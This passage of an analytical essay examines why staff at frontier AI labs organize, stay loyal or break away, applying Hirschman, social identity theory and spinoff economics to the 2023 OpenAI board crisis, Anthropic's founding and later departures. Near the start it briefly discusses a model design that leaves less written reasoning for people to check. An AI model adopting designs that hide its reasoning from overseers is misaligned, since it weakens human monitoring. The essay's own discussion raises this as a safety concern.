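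Labor law might also let staff at competing labs agree to slow down when their employers can't. The labs' executives fear that such an agreement between companies would break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete. Workers who organize in their own interest have an exemption. In Alexander's example, OpenAI's leaders tell researchers to switch to a looped transformer, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same parts of a network and so leaves less written reasoning for people to check. The researchers object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The group at OpenAI then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike over the same design. If both groups refuse to build it, neither company has to worry that the other will.

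This is an ingenious way out of a race, because each company could believe a promise made by the people who would have to do the work. But the antitrust exemption weakens when the plan becomes most useful to executives. In 1965 the Supreme Court held, in a case about coal miners, that a union can lose the exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. A joint refusal that Altman and Amodei had quietly encouraged might look very similar to such an agreement. Alexander concedes that the example may be on the edge of the law, particularly if it resembled "a nod-and-wink deal" between the two or made a purely political demand. He would still welcome it because he expects court cases to be slow and penalties light, but an employee who might have to give evidence could see it differently.

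He also concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design. He hopes an agreement between two workforces would give governments something to copy.

#### Whose interests?

The hardest objection is that such a group's members might not want what its founders want. Union members elect leaders to look after their interests, and staff at these companies own a great many shares, so an organization founded to slow a lab down could end up bargaining for faster vesting. It would also have to admit people who think safety staff already hold up too many releases, or else stay small and represent only worried staff. A partial answer is that people in this industry do sometimes organize over what their company does as well as over pay. In 2025, about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London reportedly sought to join a trade union because of the company's defence work.

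Alexander presents the October dismissals as a case for organizing. He thinks the accusations now seem false and that OpenAI probably fired people "in the vicinity of the problem", but no one has shown that much. An informal group would also have helped the three less than he implies. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a good reason, and it usually takes a signed contract to change that. Members of a recognized union can bring a representative to an interview that might lead to discipline, such as one in which security staff ask for a phone, but employees without a union generally can't. Even a recognized union couldn't protect a member who really had passed on trade secrets.

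Alexander does not expect AI staff to seek formal recognition, since a majority union has to win a secret ballot and has less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace. He also thinks their power may not last, because AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as next year. But that would be a reason to seek recognition. An informal group's only leverage is that its members are hard to replace, and it would lose that as models became able to do their work, whereas a contract signed before then would still bind the company.

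## Loyalty: what holds staff together

Most employees who disagree with a lab neither resign nor campaign against it. They stay for different reasons, though outsiders tend to call them all loyal. Suppose four researchers at one lab turn down the same offer from a rival. One thinks her lab has the best chance of making AI safe, one would follow the chief executive anywhere, one likes her team, and one will receive $3 million in shares if she stays until March. An observer can't tell from the refusals alone which of them is attached to the mission, to a leader, to colleagues or to money she hasn't yet received, but can tell from later events. The first will reconsider if the lab changes its aims, the second if the chief executive leaves, the third if her teammates leave, and the fourth once she has her shares.

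### Hirschman's loyalist

Hirschman used the word more narrowly. His loyalist stays with a declining organization longer than its quality justifies, because she is attached to it and expects that she or someone else can fix it. The researcher waiting for March stays because she faces a penalty for leaving, which Hirschman treated separately from loyalty. *Hirschman Meets Williamson* (Mike 2012) draws a similar line between loyalty that comes from investments in a particular relationship and loyalty that does not depend on them.

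Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where it looked least rational, in organizations that closely resemble their competitors. Frontier labs fit this description, since a researcher can do much the same work for similar pay at several of them. Without some loyalty, the most worried staff would leave at the first disappointment instead of staying to argue.

Hirschman also expected people who endured or gave up more to join an organization to be slower to notice its decline, because noticing it means admitting a mistake. He inferred this from a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which women who went through an embarrassing initiation rated a dull discussion group more highly than women who got in easily. Once such members do notice the decline, he expected them to protest harder than others, because they have more at stake. His book proposed an experiment to test this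 but reported no results. If he was right, a professor who gave up tenure to join a lab would be slower than colleagues to complain about its decline, but would then complain more forcefully.

### Identification

Social psychologists describe a closer tie, in which a person sees an organization as part of who she is and would lose part of herself by leaving. Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael brought the idea into management research in 1989 with *Social identity theory and the organization*, which describes identification as "a perception of oneness with a group of persons" and separates it from sharing the group's values. A researcher can think of herself as an OpenAI person while rejecting the company's strategy. She can also accept its goals without identifying with it, in which case another employer with the same goals would suit her equally well.

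Mael surveyed working students to test whether their answers distinguished identification from commitment. A statistical model that separated the two fitted the answers better than one that merged them (0.825 against 0.780, where 1 is a perfect fit), though neither fitted especially well. The distinction matters for AI labs because several claim to pursue safe AI. A shared belief in safety may bring people into the industry without tying them to one company, as Leike's quick move from OpenAI to Anthropic illustrates.

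Identification grows stronger when a group has distinctive values, prestige and visible rivals, and frontier labs have all three. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) reviews research that links identification to lower staff turnover, cooperation and self-sacrifice. Ashforth and his colleagues also warn that people who identify too strongly may suppress dissent and fail to question unethical conduct. Loyalty in Hirschman's sense delays exit and encourages voice, whereas excessive identification could discourage both. Staff may therefore report less bad news in a lab where they all describe themselves as family than in one where they only believe in the work.

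Ashforth and colleagues distinguish deep identification, which changes how people see themselves, from a temporary kind that a situation brings out. In *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael look back on their earlier article and say they would now pay less attention to the organization and more to other targets of identification, which often matter more. At a lab, these could be a research team or the safety movement.

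### Five days in November 2023

The best-documented test of these bonds began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The directors also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit. Several senior researchers quit too, including Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. The directors ran a nonprofit with no legal duty to shareholders, and they gave staff hardly any explanation.

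By Saturday night most employees had publicly backed Altman and Brockman. Talks over Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them.

On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They also wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated and two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, appointed, as Mobile World Live reported. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to dismiss Altman. The remaining directors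 were still prepared to test whether employees would leave, but late on Tuesday they gave way, and Altman returned with Taylor as chairman of a new board.

A great deal of money depended on the outcome. The investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a deal due to close in early December. A share sale in April had valued the company at $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023), so a holding worth $1 million in the spring was now worth about $3 million. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, noted that the buyers had not yet sent the money, and she thought the deal would almost certainly fall through without Altman. She also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff letter.

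### Why 747 people signed

The four bonds give different explanations of the letter, and each predicts something that the others do not.

| Bond | Reason to sign | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The directors had put the company's purpose at risk | Staff would go wherever they could best pursue that purpose |
| Leader | Staff trusted Altman | They would follow him to Microsoft as willingly as back to OpenAI |
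| Colleagues | Staff wanted to stay together, or feared standing out | People would sign because others had, some of them reluctantly |
| Money | Staff would lose the value of their shares | They would want Altman back at OpenAI and dread moving to Microsoft |

The evidence about Microsoft suggests that money held staff together. Employees later told Business Insider that nobody had wanted to work there, according to Wccftech. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would make up for the shares they would lose. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays the same report, in which a former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another source said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. These accounts come from a few unnamed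 people speaking to one outlet, so they can't show how common the view was.

Money can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had arrived since then and probably had few shares to sell in December. Even if all 23 people who did not sign were newcomers, 94 per cent of the newcomers signed. But they held promises of future shares, which would have been worth much less if the company had lost its staff.

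Attachment to Altman best explains the resignations on the first night. Pachocki and Sidor left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so they gave up more than they would have by signing the letter. Attachment explains the letter less well, because two of its most prominent signatories, Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had helped build the case against him. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written the directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying, based largely on material from Murati. He testified that he came to support Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

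Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pushed to sign the letter, which is better evidence of peer pressure than the growing number of signatures. Shontell reported more than 500 on Monday morning, and there were nearly 250 more by night, but a letter that starts circulating overnight would collect signatures through the day even if nobody felt any pressure. Anyone undecided on Monday afternoon also had to consider what it would be like to work for Altman as one of a few dozen people who had not asked for him back. Financial self-interest would have produced the same rush, since each departure made the remaining employees' shares less valuable.

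The signatories appealed to the mission. *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* (Vance, Ludlow and Savov) reports that they said they could not work with people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They also complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Each side could sincerely claim to defend the mission. A move to Microsoft is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, although an employee might have thought the mission safer with the whole team at Microsoft than with an OpenAI without staff. On the Friday after the dismissal, a governance scholar quoted by Fortune (2023) expected that staff would have to choose between getting rich and OpenAI's original purpose. The letter had let them avoid that choice, because Altman's return promised both.

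Staff also had to decide without seeing the directors' evidence. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, Altman had told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If the directors had published this on the Friday, some employees might have held back. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure whether staff believed Altman had misled the board.

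In a May 2024 interview, Toner said she thought staff had heard that the only alternatives were Altman's immediate return and the end of the company. She said some wanted the money from the share sale, some loved their team, and some were afraid to oppose Altman. She had lost her board seat in the affair, so she had reason to play down his popularity, but the mixture of motives she described fits the evidence better than any single one. Fear for the company's survival probably motivated the most staff, since a collapse would have threatened the mission, the team and the shares.

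### A threat to leave that kept people together

Hirschman described the boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, in which customers leave but promise to return if the seller changes its conduct. OpenAI's staff only threatened to leave. They wanted to keep the company as it had been before the board fired Sam Altman, so their letter threatening mass departure was also an act of cohesion. The signatories could leave together only by joining Microsoft, which had offered to take them all, and most seem to have hoped that they would never have to accept.

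The directors who had removed Altman lost. Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, as did Sutskever, who had already changed sides. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. The directors had all the formal power, but no group of employees publicly supported them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgement.

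The outcome was only partly the defeat for safety that many people describe. It showed that a board set up to put the mission before profit could not remove a chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors. Safety staff who had relied on that board lost a protection, whether or not they had signed. But the directors' stated complaint was about honesty, and a law firm's review in March 2024 concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

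The unity did not last. OpenAI completed the share sale in February 2024, at a valuation of $80 billion or more. Sutskever and Leike left in May and Murati in September. Their departures are consistent with the idea that the crisis created a temporary identification, and also with the money explanation, since people who had sold shares had less reason to stay.

### Pay against belief

In 2025 Meta offered some researchers very large pay packages to join a new AI division, and it hired several well-known people from OpenAI. At least two of its recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. The offers helped Meta recruit, but a researcher who joins for the highest pay has no particular reason to refuse a better offer later.

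OpenAI answered in August 2025 with special bonuses for about 1,000 employees, spread over two years so that they had to stay to collect them. In December it stopped making new staff wait six months before their first shares vested. A shorter wait makes a job offer more attractive, but it also means new staff lose less by leaving early. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that the most sought-after researchers now get, so competition for talent has weakened one of the main ways companies keep it.

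Anthropic relied more openly on belief. Amodei said in July 2025 that the company would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because this would be unfair to their colleagues, and that many of his staff had turned Meta down. Belief also gives staff a claim on how the company behaves. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A company that pays people to stay can keep paying them when it changes its policy, but one that relies on shared belief has to persuade them again each time, and it can lose a person like Zarkesh even if no rival makes him an offer.

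Anthropic is a poor test of whether belief keeps staff loyal, however, because employees who stayed out of belief also got rich. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the stock market valued it at about $2 trillion in November 2026, more than thirty times as much. Each share gained less because new shares diluted existing holdings, but an employee who refused Meta on principle in 2025 may also have made the better financial choice.

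### What is known about retention

Journalists most often quote retention figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. In May 2025 it estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse.

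These numbers are weak evidence of loyalty. People update their profiles late or not at all, and the firm didn't know whether those who left had resigned or lost their job, or whether they had disagreed with anything. Anthropic was much smaller and younger, so its two-year figure describes fewer people, most of them hired before the largest pay offers. The 2-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is too small to support any conclusion about culture. The estimates predate Meta's recruiting drive, the incidents of 2026 and Anthropic's listing, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for the period since.

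A retention rate does not distinguish between the four bonds, since it counts both an employee who believes in the lab's mission and one who is waiting for her shares to vest. Labs could distinguish between them using records they already have. If departures jumped in the month after a large block of shares vested, money had been holding those people. If departures jumped after the company dropped a safety promise, and mostly among staff whose shares had already vested, belief had been holding them. If people left soon after a popular manager did, that would point to personal ties, although a manager who leaves for a rival often arranges generous offers for her old team.

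## Schism: when a group leaves to found a rival

A faction that has lost an argument inside a lab can leave as a group if its members trust one another and someone will fund the new organization. Researchers have studied how this happens in churches, protest movements, joint ventures and manufacturing firms.

### The stages of a breakaway

Dyck and Starke (1999), in *The formation of breakaway organizations*, interviewed people at 11 church congregations from which a group had left to form a new organization. They found six stages in these breakaways, with a trigger event between each stage and the next. The last column of the table applies the stages to an imaginary lab.

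| Stage | Event that ends it | In an imaginary lab |
|---|---|---|
| Relative harmony | Someone introduces conflicting ideas | Staff mostly agree until a researcher proposes that the lab stop selling its models |
| Idea development | Something makes the ideas legitimate | A few colleagues work out the proposal, and the chief scientist endorses it |
| Change | Opponents take alarm | The group starts research that will never lead to a product, and the sales staff notice |
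| Resistance | Views polarize | The sales staff lobby against the research, and a staff vote forces everyone to choose a side |
| Intense conflict | The dissenters find a justification for leaving | Each side accuses the other of bad faith, and then the lab signs a large sales contract |
| Exit | | The group resigns and founds its own lab |

Dyck and Starke also studied three organizations in which a group nearly left but stayed. A harmonizing event replaced the polarizing one, and the process ended in what they call dissonant harmony, where people still disagree but remain together. On this account, when reconciliation fails, it fails between the stages of resistance and intense conflict. In the imaginary lab, the chief executive could have cancelled the vote and given the group two years and a fixed budget to show what its research could do. The offer would need to come before everyone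 had publicly taken a side, because afterward it would look like a trick or a surrender.

The model is a useful description, but three cases are too few to show that a harmonizing event prevents a split. The organizations that held together may have had milder quarrels to begin with. A polarizing event is also hard to recognize at the time, and people who know that a split followed tend to remember some meeting as the turning point.

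*Upheavals in Congregations* (1996), also by Dyck and Starke, covers 11 split congregations, probably the same ones. Members who stayed were more likely to describe the conflict as one about authority, while those who left were more likely to describe it as one about doctrine, so an outsider who interviews only the leavers will hear mostly about principle. Both descriptions can be right, because when a group wants the organization to change its beliefs and the leaders refuse, they disagree about both the belief and who gets to decide it.

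The breakaway congregations did well right after the split while the parent congregations still struggled, but the two groups' performance later converged. A new organization begins with committed members who agree with one another, and it probably loses some of that advantage as it grows and recruits.

A dispute over doctrine seems most likely to end in a split when members think a change has turned the group into something else. In *Should we stay or should we go?*, the psychologists Sani and Todman tested this idea on Church of England officials who opposed the ordination of women. Those who thought the new rule changed a central part of the church's identity tended to feel that this identity had been subverted. Officials who felt this way also tended to think that they could not voice dissent and that the church was no longer a single body, and those who thought so were more likely to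 intend to leave. Wagoner, Barreto and Rinella (2019) object in *When "we" leave "them"* that earlier research had mostly measured whether individuals meant to leave, although a schism also requires them to create or join another group.

### Pressure from outside

The process model focuses on events inside the organization, but Deborah Balser argued in 1997, from a comparison of four social movement organizations, that outside conditions also help determine whether factions form and whether they split. These include political opportunities, repression by the authorities, the supply of money and members, and relations with other organizations in the movement. People with different views can share an organization for years until a hostile government or a loss of funds forces them to choose between those views.

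After a conservative party won the 1992 Czech election, the government harassed the environmental group Hnutí Duha, which also lost public support and money. Its members' ideological differences sharpened, and the group split later in the decade. American church denominations have similarly tended to split around mergers and other attempts at consolidation, which disturb existing arrangements for sharing resources.

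Not all conflict in a movement leads to schism. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, complain that scholars often lump different forms of conflict together. They give the example of Booker T. Washington, who advised Black Americans to accommodate white oppression and progress gradually, and W.E.B. Du Bois, who called for constant agitation. The argument between Washington and Du Bois made the choice between the two strategies clearer to others. A lab where people argue openly about strategy may get the same benefit.

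Balser's argument needs some adjustment for frontier labs. Scarcity divided the Czech group, and a lab short of computing power may similarly have to choose between safety research and its next product, making the supporters of each compete. But investors have also had a great deal of money to put into AI, which makes a schism easier because the losing side can get funding for a new organization. Labs could therefore split in a boom as well as in a slump.

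### Faultlines

Neither account explains where an organization will divide. Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan proposed in 1998 that groups tend to split along faultlines, which divide members by several characteristics at once. A faultline is strong when the characteristics coincide. Suppose a lab's eight-person leadership has four researchers who joined before 2020, live in London and worry about catastrophe, and four sales executives who joined later, live in San Francisco and don't worry about it. All these differences separate the same two groups, so any quarrel between a researcher and an executive is likely to draw in the rest. The faultline would be weaker if two of the researchers had joined late and two of the executives lived in London, because each person would then have something in common with someone in the other group.

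A group whose members all differ from one another has no strong faultline either, because nobody has an obvious ally. Lau and Murnighan therefore expected the strongest faultlines in groups of moderate diversity. Their article was theoretical and had no sample.

Jiatao Li and Donald Hambrick studied 71 management groups in joint ventures, where members already belong to sides because each parent company appoints some of the managers (*Factional Groups*, 2005). The more the two sides differed demographically, the more the group disagreed over its tasks, the more its members disliked one another, and the less they worked together. Groups with these problems tended to perform worse. Li and Hambrick collected their data in two waves, which makes it easier to tell causes from effects than a single survey would.

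Those managers could not easily leave as a group to start a rival, so the study shows how faultlines damage a team, not how they lead to schism. *Organizational Demographic Faultlines* (2021) reports that most work on small groups agrees that faultlines increase conflict and reduce cohesion, and describes attempts to apply the idea to whole organizations as recent. The small-group research covers groups the size of an AI company's founding team, but not a company of several thousand people, where most employees never meet.

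In AI labs, where people worked before, which conferences they attend, or whom they would call about a worrying test result might be a better faultline than age or sex. People who have all three in common can act together quickly when a dispute begins.

### Employees who found competitors

Economists have studied the same event from the new company's side. In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2009) ask why employees so often leave a firm to compete with it. Other theories hold that employees leave to keep a discovery for themselves, to pursue an idea the firm avoids because it would hurt existing sales, or to practise on their own the trade they learned there. Klepper and Thompson argue that the histories of the most successful spin-offs point instead to disagreement among senior people about technology or management.

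#### The model

In one model of why managers leave to found rivals, a firm chooses a strategy *x* without knowing the best strategy, *θ*. The firm is worth *A* − (*θ* − *x*)², so it is worth less the further its strategy is from the best one. Each manager receives imperfect evidence about *θ*, tells the others her opinion, and revises it after hearing theirs. The firm then follows an average of their opinions, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager leaves to start her own firm once the squared gap between her preferred strategy and the firm's is at least *k*, the cost of starting one.

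Suppose five managers with equal influence are choosing how much of the budget to spend on a new kind of model, on a scale from 0 to 10. Four prefer 4 and the fifth prefers 9, so the firm chooses the average, 5. The fifth manager thinks this choice loses the firm value equal to the square of its distance from her ideal, in millions of dollars, which is $16 million. If starting a rival would cost $20 million, she stays. Then the owners bring in a chief executive who ignores her, and the firm moves to 4. Her estimate of the loss rises to $25 million and she leaves, although nobody has changed their mind about the budget. She would also have left under the old arrangement if investors who liked her idea had cut the cost of starting a rival to $12 million.

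Such a model must explain why people who share their evidence continue to disagree. If the managers knew exactly how reliable each person's evidence was, they would all reach the same conclusion. Klepper and Thompson assume that in some firms one manager has better information than the rest, but the others can't tell, so they treat her opinion like anyone else's. She knows how good her evidence is and gives it more weight than they do, but she would never need to leave if she controlled every decision.

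Disagreement among managers also explains why firms lose more people to spin-offs in middle age than at other times. Managers in a new firm have little evidence to disagree about, and by the time the firm is old, they have so much that their opinions have converged. Anything that reduces existing managers' influence, such as a takeover, makes a departure more likely.

#### The evidence from industry

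The model fits several patterns found in studies of different industries. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, the rate of spin-offs rises until a firm is about 14 years old. The rate also tends to rise around a takeover, particularly by a company from another industry, and after a chief executive arrives from outside. Better firms produce more spin-offs, and in most of the industries studied their spin-offs are also better. Spin-offs usually outperform other new companies.

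Seven groups left Olds Motor Works, an early American car maker, to found other companies. Its founder, Ransom Olds, had given up control to a wealthy investor, Samuel Smith, clashed with him over larger cars and manufacturing defects, and had to leave in 1904. Two years later the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a new four-cylinder car. When Smith and his son withdrew their support at the last minute, the two employees left to build it with money from another car maker. Their new backers were reluctant to produce their next design, so in 1909 they left again and founded Hudson with other former Olds employees.

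Eight people founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957 after falling out with their employer, and the company went on to produce 24 spin-offs. Its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not at first see the full potential of integrated circuits, and two groups left to make them. In 1968 Moore and Fairchild's head, Robert Noyce, became frustrated with its parent company and also left, to found Intel.

Klepper and Thompson list the causes of 13 leading spin-offs in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986. Five arose from disagreement about strategy and eight from conflict with management, with Fairchild in both groups. The remaining one, Zilog, came from personal tensions. Complaints about stock options contributed to two. Much of the evidence is the founders' own testimony, which is a weakness because founders, like the leavers in the church study, would rather say they left over an idea than over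 their pay. Klepper and Thompson also chose leading firms, so the sample contains few founders whose rejected idea turned out to be bad.

Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, avoided the second problem by using data on every company that entered the American car industry from 1895 to 1966. He used the theory to explain why the industry gathered around Detroit, where four successful early firms had produced many spinoffs. This is better evidence that good firms produce good spinoffs than that disagreement is the cause, because the founders might instead have learned more at good firms.

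Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, add that some people leave to continue an old idea that their employer is abandoning. Because the parent company has changed direction, the leavers can claim to have stayed faithful, like a congregation that rejects a new doctrine.

Klepper and Thompson's model has only one dissatisfied manager, so it doesn't explain how a faction leaves. Somebody has to recruit the others. *Jewels in the crown*, an interview study of employees who became founders, calls the recruiters ringleaders, and one of them told the researchers that he had taken the best engineers from his old firm. Klepper and Thompson's model also compares the total value of two companies without accounting for how much of each the manager would own, which matters a great deal to a researcher with unvested shares.

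### How Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and ran its safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they train on more data. By 2020 he was vice president of research. According to The New Indian Express, he left in December 2020 with several colleagues and his sister Daniela, who was vice president of safety and policy, and they launched Anthropic four weeks later.

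#### Earlier ties

The seven founders had only four weeks to come together, but they had known one another for years. Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah had shared a house in San Francisco with the Amodeis before any of them worked on OpenAI's models, and Dario Amodei had once tutored Olah in mathematics. Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, and the same four and Jack Clark helped write its paper on GPT-3. The group shared a belief about safety, a research programme and, in several cases, a home or a family. Lau and Murnighan would call that a strong faultline, although many of these ties also linked the group to colleagues who stayed, such as their other co-authors.

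#### What the two sides say

OpenAI announced the departure on 29 December 2020 in friendly terms, presenting it as a difference of interest rather than a quarrel. It thanked Amodei and said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman wished them well.

The founders describe a disagreement about how to build a dangerous technology. Amodei has said that his group believed in scaling but thought that it would not make models safe on its own. In a 2024 interview, he said that the issue was how to commercialize the technology. He denied the common assumption among outsiders that the group left because of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 or because OpenAI had begun to sell its models. He also said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people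 you trust. In later interviews he has questioned the honesty of leaders he worked for.

Other accounts focus more on power. The journalist Keach Hagey has reported disputes between Amodei and Brockman over who would work on language models, and a meeting at which Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to criticize him to the board, which they denied. Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because he stayed at OpenAI in 2020 and such a change would have affected him as a senior researcher.

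Nobody disputes who left or when, or that they cared about safety, but people still disagree about whether the main cause was safety, trust in Altman or control of research. They also disagree about whether OpenAI was actually behaving less safely at the time than the leavers wanted. The accounts divide much as they did in the congregations, where those who left talked about doctrine and those who stayed talked about authority. Doctrine and authority are especially hard to separate at an AI lab, because people who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe have a principled reason to care who runs the research.

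#### The trigger

It is unclear whether a single event triggered the split. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, OpenAI began selling access to it in June, and Microsoft received an exclusive licence to the underlying model in September. The model's success probably legitimized the group's ideas, in Dyck and Starke's terms, because it showed that scaling worked. It also made the disagreement about safety more urgent, since the company now had something to sell. The meeting that Hagey describes fits their idea of a polarizing event better than any product launch. If Sutskever is right that Altman did not answer Amodei's conditions, OpenAI may also have missed a chance to keep the group by offering a clear compromise.

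The process model fits the stage of change less well. In the model, dissenters introduce new ideas and other members resist them, but OpenAI embraced scaling and continued it after the group left. The company had also changed in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary and gained a new chief executive. The departing group could therefore see itself as keeping an old commitment, as in Thompson and Chen's account, while OpenAI could see it as wanting control.

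#### The money

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supported Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Both were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity as efficient as possible. Some of its members worry about AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also put in tens of millions. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX later invested $500 million for non-voting shares.

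These investors could judge an idea about AI safety more easily than most venture capitalists in 2021. Klepper and Thompson's model requires outsiders like these, who understand the idea better than the firm's managers do. California courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join competitors, which makes leaving even easier.

Of the four possible motives, shared belief best fits the founding of Anthropic. The founders left together, found backers who shared their worries, and gave outsiders with no financial stake a say over the board. Money is a poor explanation, because in 2020 they were leaving the leading start-up in the field for one with no product, and their later wealth is not evidence of what they expected then. Status and personal quarrels also played a part, though outsiders can't measure how much. At Anthropic, Amodei gained the control of research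 that, according to Sutskever, he had sought at OpenAI.

### Departures that look similar

Several other founders have left frontier labs since then, and newspapers tend to call every departure a defection. People who left over a belief would mostly go to the same place and run it differently from their old employer. People who left for money would take the best offer, even from the company they had left. Those who left for status would seek titles and control they lacked before, and those who left over a personal quarrel might still agree with their old employer's strategy. These signs often appear together, so each verdict below is a judgement about which motive explains the most.

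#### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI employee, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had not worked there. They announced that the company would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it was built.

Belief best explains why Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, because the company's plan gave up the revenue that every larger lab was pursuing. The plan also resembles OpenAI's original idea of a research lab free of commercial pressure, so it fits Thompson and Chen's account of old ideas well. A personal breach is the next best explanation, since it is hard to imagine Sutskever working comfortably under a chief executive he had tried to remove. But this was barely a schism, since Leike went to Anthropic and the rest of OpenAI's safety staff scattered.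 Gross left for Meta a year later, and Sutskever then became Safe Superintelligence's chief executive.

#### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, on the same day as two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. She said she wanted time to explore on her own. In February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab, with Zoph as chief technology officer and John Schulman as chief scientist. Schulman had spent some months at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Much of the early staff came from OpenAI. The company raised $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product.

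Like Anthropic, Murati's company began with one or two vice presidents and a group of well-known researchers from OpenAI. But its founders made no shared accusation against OpenAI, and McGrew, who resigned with Murati, did not join. In January 2026, Zoph and two other founding members, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI. Murati's company and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of why Zoph had left, and press reports described a dispute over the startup's direction and who would make technical decisions.

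People who had left OpenAI because they thought it was dangerous would find it hard to return 16 months later. Status, meaning control over one's own company and research, best explains the founding and also fits the reported dispute. Money was probably also a motive both times, though nobody outside knows what OpenAI offered. The episode also resembles that of the car makers who left Olds and then left their next company three years later. A group formed around talent rather than a disputed belief has less reason to stay together when its members first disagree.

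#### xAI

Musk had 11 co-founders at xAI. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left for a start-up in early 2025. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026, citing his health. In February, within two weeks of SpaceX buying xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced that they were leaving. According to press reports, the other five co-founders were gone by the end of March.

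This was a heavier loss of founders than any other lab has suffered. The founders left over two years, for different reasons and destinations, and no single rival emerged, so it was not a schism. Klepper and Thompson's model does explain the timing of the last departures. A takeover reduces the influence of existing managers, and Musk was reorganizing the company at the time. Olds lost its best people in a similar way under an owner who would not share control.

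No shared belief explains the exits, although Babuschkin's plans suggest that belief mattered to him. Influence over the work is a form of status, and losing it probably best explains the cluster of exits in February and March. The purchase also made leaving easier by turning their xAI holdings into shares in a company that was about to go public. Reporters have described friction with Musk, but that does not explain why someone would leave for health reasons or join a rival before the friction began.

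#### Meta

Yann LeCun's departure from Meta at the end of 2025 is closest to the car and semiconductor cases. He had founded the company's AI research lab and had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2025 Meta put a newcomer, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division that invested heavily in such models. LeCun left to found a company that builds models of the physical world. He had all three things Klepper and Thompson's account requires: a rejected idea, a boss from outside and investors willing to fund the alternative. His beliefs about the technology best explain his departure, though he had once run the lab and may also have minded the loss of rank. He did not leave over safety, because he thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated.

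## Lab traits that predict schism or cohesion

The accounts of Anthropic, xAI and the other breakaways all explain departures after they happened. Using the theories to predict a departure requires traits that an outsider could look up before a lab splits. The table lists ten such traits.

| Trait | What an outsider can check | Expected effect | Theory behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several logics at the core | Whether safety and sales staff both have a say in releases | More conflict | Besharov and Smith |
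| Conflict over ends | Whether dissenters want a different method or a different purpose | More danger of schism | Pache and Santos |
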